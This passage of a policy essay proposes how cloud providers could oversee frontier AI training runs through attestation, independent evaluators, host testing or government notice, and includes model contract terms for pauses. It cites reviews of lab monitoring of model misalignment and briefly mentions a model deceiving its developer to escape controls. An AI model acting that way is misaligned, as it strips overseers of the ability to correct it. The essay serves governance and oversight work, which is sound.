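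Compute is the more practical measure for a host, which can estimate it from its own billing records but can't measure perplexity without access to the model. If a lab reported its own score, the host would have to trust it. Attestation might again help. The lab could run its model on a secret text from the host inside the protected area, and the host would receive only the score. Keeping the text secret until the test would make it harder for the lab to train on it beforehand, and scoring by character rather than by token would make different labs' results easier to compare. The lab would still have to agree to the test, and a host with that much cooperation might do better to ask for an attested result from a test for dangerous abilities.

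## How a customer's training could be judged and stopped

A host that knows about a planned frontier run still needs a way to find out whether the model is becoming dangerous, and a way to stop the training if it is. It would probably be best for an independent evaluator to test the model, and for the host's contract to require the customer to give the evaluator access. The evaluator would decide whether a pause was necessary, and the host would carry it out.

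Before a training run, the host and the customer would have to agree on what counts as too dangerous, what evidence the customer must supply, who reviews it, who decides, what the host does after the decision, and how the customer can appeal. Existing contracts let hosts suspend customers but don't settle most of these points.

### A worrying test halfway through a run

Alder, an invented lab, has little revenue, hasn't signed the Seoul commitments and has no published safety framework. It rents 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a hyperscaler for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run will take about 64 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the cluster costs $7.2 million a day, or about $460 million for the run.

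On day 32, Alder tests a checkpoint on a small group of volunteers who have studied some biology. With the model's help, they do far better at planning a biological weapon than volunteers who have only internet search. The result is alarming, though the group is too small for it to be conclusive.

Real labs have had similar warnings. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply to a critic that his company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply in full.

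Today, Alder's managers would decide alone what to do. California's law applies to the run because it has passed 10^26 FLOP, but Alder's revenue is too low for the law to require a safety framework. The result probably isn't a "critical safety incident" that Alder must report, because that term covers only events such as actual harm or a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules would give the host little reason to intervene.

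The host would probably never hear about the test. If a worried employee told the host, it could try to suspend Alder as a security risk, or call the government, as Amazon did about Claude Fable 5. But it would have no evidence of its own and no agreed way to restart the run if the alarm was false. If nobody acted, Alder would finish the model 32 days later.

### How dangerous, and how sure?

The host could use its own framework to judge Alder's model. But Amazon's and Google's frameworks would rarely stop a training run, and Alder could fairly complain that a competitor had written the rules.

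Alternatively, the host could require Alder to publish a framework and follow it. Labs could then choose methods that suit their models, but they could also write lenient frameworks or weaken them later. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, objected that Anthropic had abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

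A contract could let the customer change its own safety framework between training runs but not during one. The customer would follow the version in force when the run began. The host would set minimum requirements: tests during training, conditions for a pause, and thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

The parties would also have to decide how much evidence justifies a pause, since tests of a half-trained model will seldom be conclusive. A rough calculation helps here. If Alder's chips sit idle for two weeks, the pause costs about $100 million. Let p be the probability that finishing the run as planned leads to a catastrophe, and H the cost of that catastrophe. If the pause would prevent it, the pause is worth its cost when

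p × H > $100 million

If H is $1 billion, the damage figure in California's law, p would have to be above 10%. If H is $100 billion, far less than the Covid pandemic cost, p would only have to be above 0.1%. These thresholds double if a pause works only half the time.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, but they suggest that fairly weak evidence can justify a short pause. Alder would lose far more by abandoning the model for good, so that should require much stronger evidence.

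### Four designs

| Design | What information moves | Who decides on a pause | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer attests that it follows its framework | A signed statement and perhaps a summary of tests, to the host | The customer | Some staff and legal time | The customer is mistaken or dishonest, and nobody notices |
| An independent evaluator reports | Access to the model and safety records, to the evaluator; a short finding, to the host | The evaluator, under the contract | Scarce specialists, and up to two weeks for a review | The evaluator sees too little or depends on the lab |
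| The host tests the model | Access to the model, to the host | The host | A testing team, and the customer's trust | The host acts in its own commercial interest |
| The customer or host notifies a government | The size of the run and serious test results, to a public body | The government, if it has the power | Public experts and secure systems | The government is too slow, lacks authority or acts on weak evidence |

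### When the customer attests

Under the first design, a senior executive at Alder would sign a statement before the run and after each round of tests, confirming that the company was following its framework. The host would check that each statement had arrived and covered the right points. It would see no weights, data or detailed results, so Alder would have little reason to worry about its secrets or the host's interests as a competitor.

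If Alder's framework required a pause after the test on day 32, its executive would have to order one or sign a false statement. A false statement would breach the contract and give the host clear grounds to suspend the run. A hyperscaler could adopt this design more quickly than the others.

The biggest weakness is that Alder would be judging its own work. Its staff might sincerely decide the result was a fluke, sign the statement and continue. A company can also be wrong about its safeguards for a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk.

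Outsiders sometimes catch simpler errors. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic had invited that criticism by sharing its work, but under simple attestation Alder would not have to show its survey to anyone.

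### What METR's reviews show about outside evaluation

The best recent evidence on what an independent evaluator needs comes from METR's work at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers had only the internal version of the August report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

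Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring, an important safeguard, was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but did not change their overall conclusion.

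That difference could decide whether Alder should continue training. Weak safeguards may not matter yet in a model that can't do much harm, but Alder's model may already be capable of serious harm, so the case for continuing would depend heavily on its safeguards. An evaluator who saw only a public summary could easily trust those safeguards too much.

METR has since had much wider access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR used a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. A host and a customer could disagree in the same way about a checkpoint, so the contract should settle in advance whose judgment counts.

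Even with good access, an evaluator may not have enough evidence to judge a model halfway through training. METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report partly because of evidence from after Claude Opus 4.6's release, including the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field of research. Nobody outside Alder has used its checkpoint, so its evaluator would have to rely on tests and internal records.

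#### How long would Alder have to wait?

A short evaluation can take about two weeks. METR had ten business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

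If Alder kept training for two weeks during a similar review, the run would go from 50% to about 72% complete. If it stopped and left the chips idle, it would lose about $100 million. An evaluator who had prepared the biology tests before the run and already knew Alder's systems could probably give a first answer in a few days.

Anthropic is trying an arrangement closer to this. In October 2026 it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. But METR's reviews at Anthropic cover misalignment and automated research, so Alder would need a different team with expertise in biology.

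#### Trade secrets

Labs have good reason to worry about letting outsiders see their unreleased models. The usual reply is that the evaluator can keep the evidence secret and publish only its conclusions. Anthropic and METR did roughly this for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence.

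A host would need even less information. The evaluator could tell it only whether the run may continue or must pause, and how long any pause must last. But then neither the host nor the public could check the evaluator's reasoning.

Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. Working on the lab's own machines, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, would reduce this risk because the model wouldn't have to leave the lab's systems.

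#### Can a lab's guest be independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a research center that also hosts lab employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss those supervisors.

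This is a serious objection to voluntary review, but I think the host could answer part of it. If Alder's cloud contract required it to keep an approved evaluator throughout the run, Alder couldn't dismiss the evaluator after a bad result without risking its access to the cluster. The host could pay the evaluator from a fee it charged all frontier customers, so neither side could reward a favorable report. Conflict-of-interest rules would still be necessary, and the small number of qualified people would remain a problem.

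Under such a contract, Alder would report the test on day 32 to the evaluator, who could order a pause. Alder would know that hiding the result was a breach, and the evaluator would have access to records that could reveal it.

### When the host tests the model itself

The host could instead ask Alder for access to the checkpoint and run its own tests. Amazon and Microsoft have staff who test other developers' models, and the checkpoint is already in the host's data center. If the tests confirmed the danger, the host could stop the run the same day.

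This speed has a serious drawback, because the host is often the customer's rival, its shareholder, or both. A rival might exaggerate a risk to delay a competing model, while a shareholder might overlook one to protect its investment. These pressures won't fully offset each other, since a host could be strict with Alder, in which it owns nothing, and lenient with a lab that pays it billions.

The host could separate its testers from the staff who build its own models, and promise not to use the testers' findings to compete. AWS makes a similar promise about customers' content. The separation would help protect Alder's secrets, but the testers and those staff would still work for the same executives. The other three designs offer a more convincing answer because they let somebody else decide.

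#### Liability for a bad review

A host that reviews a model may become partly responsible for it. American courts often follow section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a standard summary of the law on civil wrongs. Under that section, someone who carelessly performs a task that protects third parties may be liable to them if, for example, others relied on him to do it. If the host wrongly cleared Alder's model and a terrorist used it in an attack, the victims could argue that Alder had relied on the host's tests.

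Alder could promise to cover the host's losses, but a startup couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. The best reply to the objection is that ignorance carries some risk too, since a host might face a claim for ignoring a specific warning. Attestation and independent evaluation expose the host to less risk because the host doesn't judge the model, though it could still be blamed for failing to enforce a pause.

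Legislators could reduce the risk by protecting hosts that act in good faith. The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would address a narrower problem by letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. Its sponsors are mainly worried about China. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes one of them, Representative Josh Gottheimer, as saying it would give companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing". A similar law for safety pauses would have to cover American customers too.

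#### Power over who may build AI

If three companies could halt any training run in their data centers, they would have great power over who may build AI. The usual reply is that they already have much of this power, since they decide who gets scarce chips and can turn a startup away without giving a reason. Published standards and an appeals process would make that power easier to challenge.

I find this reply convincing only where the host gives up its discretion. If the host writes the standard, runs the tests and decides the result, publishing the rules won't help Alder much. Using an independent evaluator avoids most of this problem, and attestation avoids nearly all of it until someone alleges a breach. Microsoft's 2023 proposal for licensed data centers would have left the licensing to governments, which are at least accountable to voters.

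### When a government decides

A government could also write the rules and have the host help enforce them, as Heim and colleagues propose. In Alder's case, the host would notify a public body of the planned run, and Alder would send that body the test result from day 32. Government experts could then examine the model and order a pause.

This design best addresses the objections about private power and conflicts of interest. Unlike any single contract, a government order could also still apply if Alder moved its model to another host in the country. Trade secrets would still be at risk, although government experts don't sell a competing model.

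The main weakness of notices is that they achieve little if the recipient can't act on them. Members of Congress have proposed ways to change that. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A bipartisan bill described in Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm".

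The details of such a power would matter a great deal to Alder. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The bill would effectively leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Safety advocates objected that this draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to revise it. A biological weapon could easily reach the bill's damage threshold, but it would be harder to show, from one small test of an unfinished model, that the threat was real.

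Governments can also act too hastily. The controls that the American government hurriedly imposed on Claude Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks, and a pause that long would cost Alder over $100 million. Any law should therefore give the customer a quick way to challenge an order.

### What the contract would need

The host can use an independent evaluator without waiting for legislation. It could put the following terms in its contracts for clusters large enough to train a frontier model. The numbers are only a starting point for negotiation.

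| Term | What it would require | In Alder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 60 days before a run above 10^26 FLOP, the customer gives the planned compute and dates and names its framework, its evaluator and any other hosts | The host and evaluator have two months to prepare |
| Checkpoint tests | The customer tests for severe risks at each quarter of the planned compute and after later rounds of training | Tests on days 16, 32, 48 and 64, then after post-training |
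| Warning | The customer tells the evaluator within 24 hours about any result near a threshold | Warning by day 33 |
| First check | The evaluator has three days to examine the result while training continues | Answer by day 36, with the run about 56% complete |
| Pause | The evaluator can order a pause of up to 14 days, with written reasons to the customer | Pause until day 50 at the latest, unless the evaluator extends it |
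| Preservation | The customer saves a checkpoint, and the host stores it without reading, copying or deleting it | Alder can resume from where it stopped |
| Reinstatement | The evaluator lists conditions and checks within five days whether the customer has met them | Alder improves its security and safeguards, then resumes |
| Appeal | Three outside experts decide within seven days, and the pause continues meanwhile | A decision by day 43 if Alder appeals at once |

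Preserving the weights makes an early pause much easier to justify. Labs save checkpoints anyway, so stopping a run needn't destroy any work. If the host terminated Alder's contract instead, Alder might have to move its files in a hurry, which would be bad for security and for Alder. A paused model is still worth stealing, so the host should keep protecting the files, and Alder should keep the encryption keys.

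The pause should apply only to the run, so that Alder could still use the chips for safety tests or smaller models and recover part of the $7.2 million a day. To discourage careless orders, the host could refund half the cost of idle chips if the appeal panel found that the evaluator had no reasonable basis for the pause. The money could come from the fund that pays evaluators. It shouldn't come out of the evaluator's own fee, because that would give the evaluator a reason to clear doubtful models.

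The parties also need to decide what happens if the evaluator hasn't finished after 14 days. Letting training resume automatically would protect Alder from indefinite delay, but a dangerous run could then restart because the evaluator was short of staff. A reasonable compromise would allow one 14-day extension, with new written reasons, and require the appeal panel to approve anything longer.

Alder could qualify for reinstatement without proving that its model is harmless. It might remove detailed material about pathogens from the remaining training data, restrict which employees can use the checkpoints, and show before release that its safeguards will work. If later tests still found that the model gave serious help with weapons, and no safeguard was adequate, Alder's own framework would require a permanent pause. The contract could then bar Alder from releasing the model, though the host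 would have little control over copies elsewhere.

### If the customer moves to another host

A pause by one host may not stop a determined customer. At 16-bit precision, a model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which takes less than half an hour to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. The checkpoint needed to restart training is several times larger but still easy to move. Alder might have copied its latest one elsewhere before the host noticed a problem.

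Finding another 100,000 chips would be harder, because labs often reserve them long in advance. The delay might persuade Alder to address the evaluator's concerns. But a lab with several hosts, or its own data center, could move much faster. The contract should therefore forbid a customer from resuming a paused run elsewhere, and require it to tell any new host about the pause. If the customer broke these terms, the first host could claim damages, though the claim might come too late to prevent harm.

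Joint adoption would work better, and shipping offers a precedent. Private classification societies inspect ships, and owners could once easily escape a strict society by moving to a lenient one. The leading societies agreed that a ship's new society must obtain the ship's record from the old one and make sure the owner carries out overdue repairs. Cloud companies could adopt the same rule for paused training runs. Evaluators could pass on the findings so that the companies wouldn't have to exchange customers' secrets.

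Such an agreement could raise competition concerns, since the hosts sell rival models and would be agreeing on when to refuse service. Those concerns would be smaller if the hosts adopted common safety terms, left individual findings to independent evaluators, and gave customers a fair appeal. They shouldn't agree on prices or on a list of labs to exclude. Companies that make synthetic DNA have a similar arrangement, in which competing members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers.

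#### A place in the Manchester Compact?

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could bring in more hosts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the proposal's four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

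None of the four mentions cloud companies, but a duty on hosts would fit the first three well. Governments could ask hosts to rent frontier-scale clusters only to customers that accept independent checks and a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These could include model contract terms and a common format for evaluators' findings. The institute has also offered to help with independent evaluations, which would be useful for a small lab such as Alder.

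The politics are difficult. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board, but the G20 had recently backed an American push to avoid creating new AI regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). The United States might accept contract terms more easily than a new agency, because existing companies and evaluators could carry them out. China's participation would matter most for labs that train in Chinese data centers, where Microsoft, Amazon and Google could do little.

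Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law. Meanwhile, the three hyperscalers could try the terms on a few customers. They could start with labs that haven't signed the Seoul commitments, provided they later applied the same terms to OpenAI and Anthropic. Otherwise Alder would have good reason to suspect that the terms were meant to protect its larger competitors.
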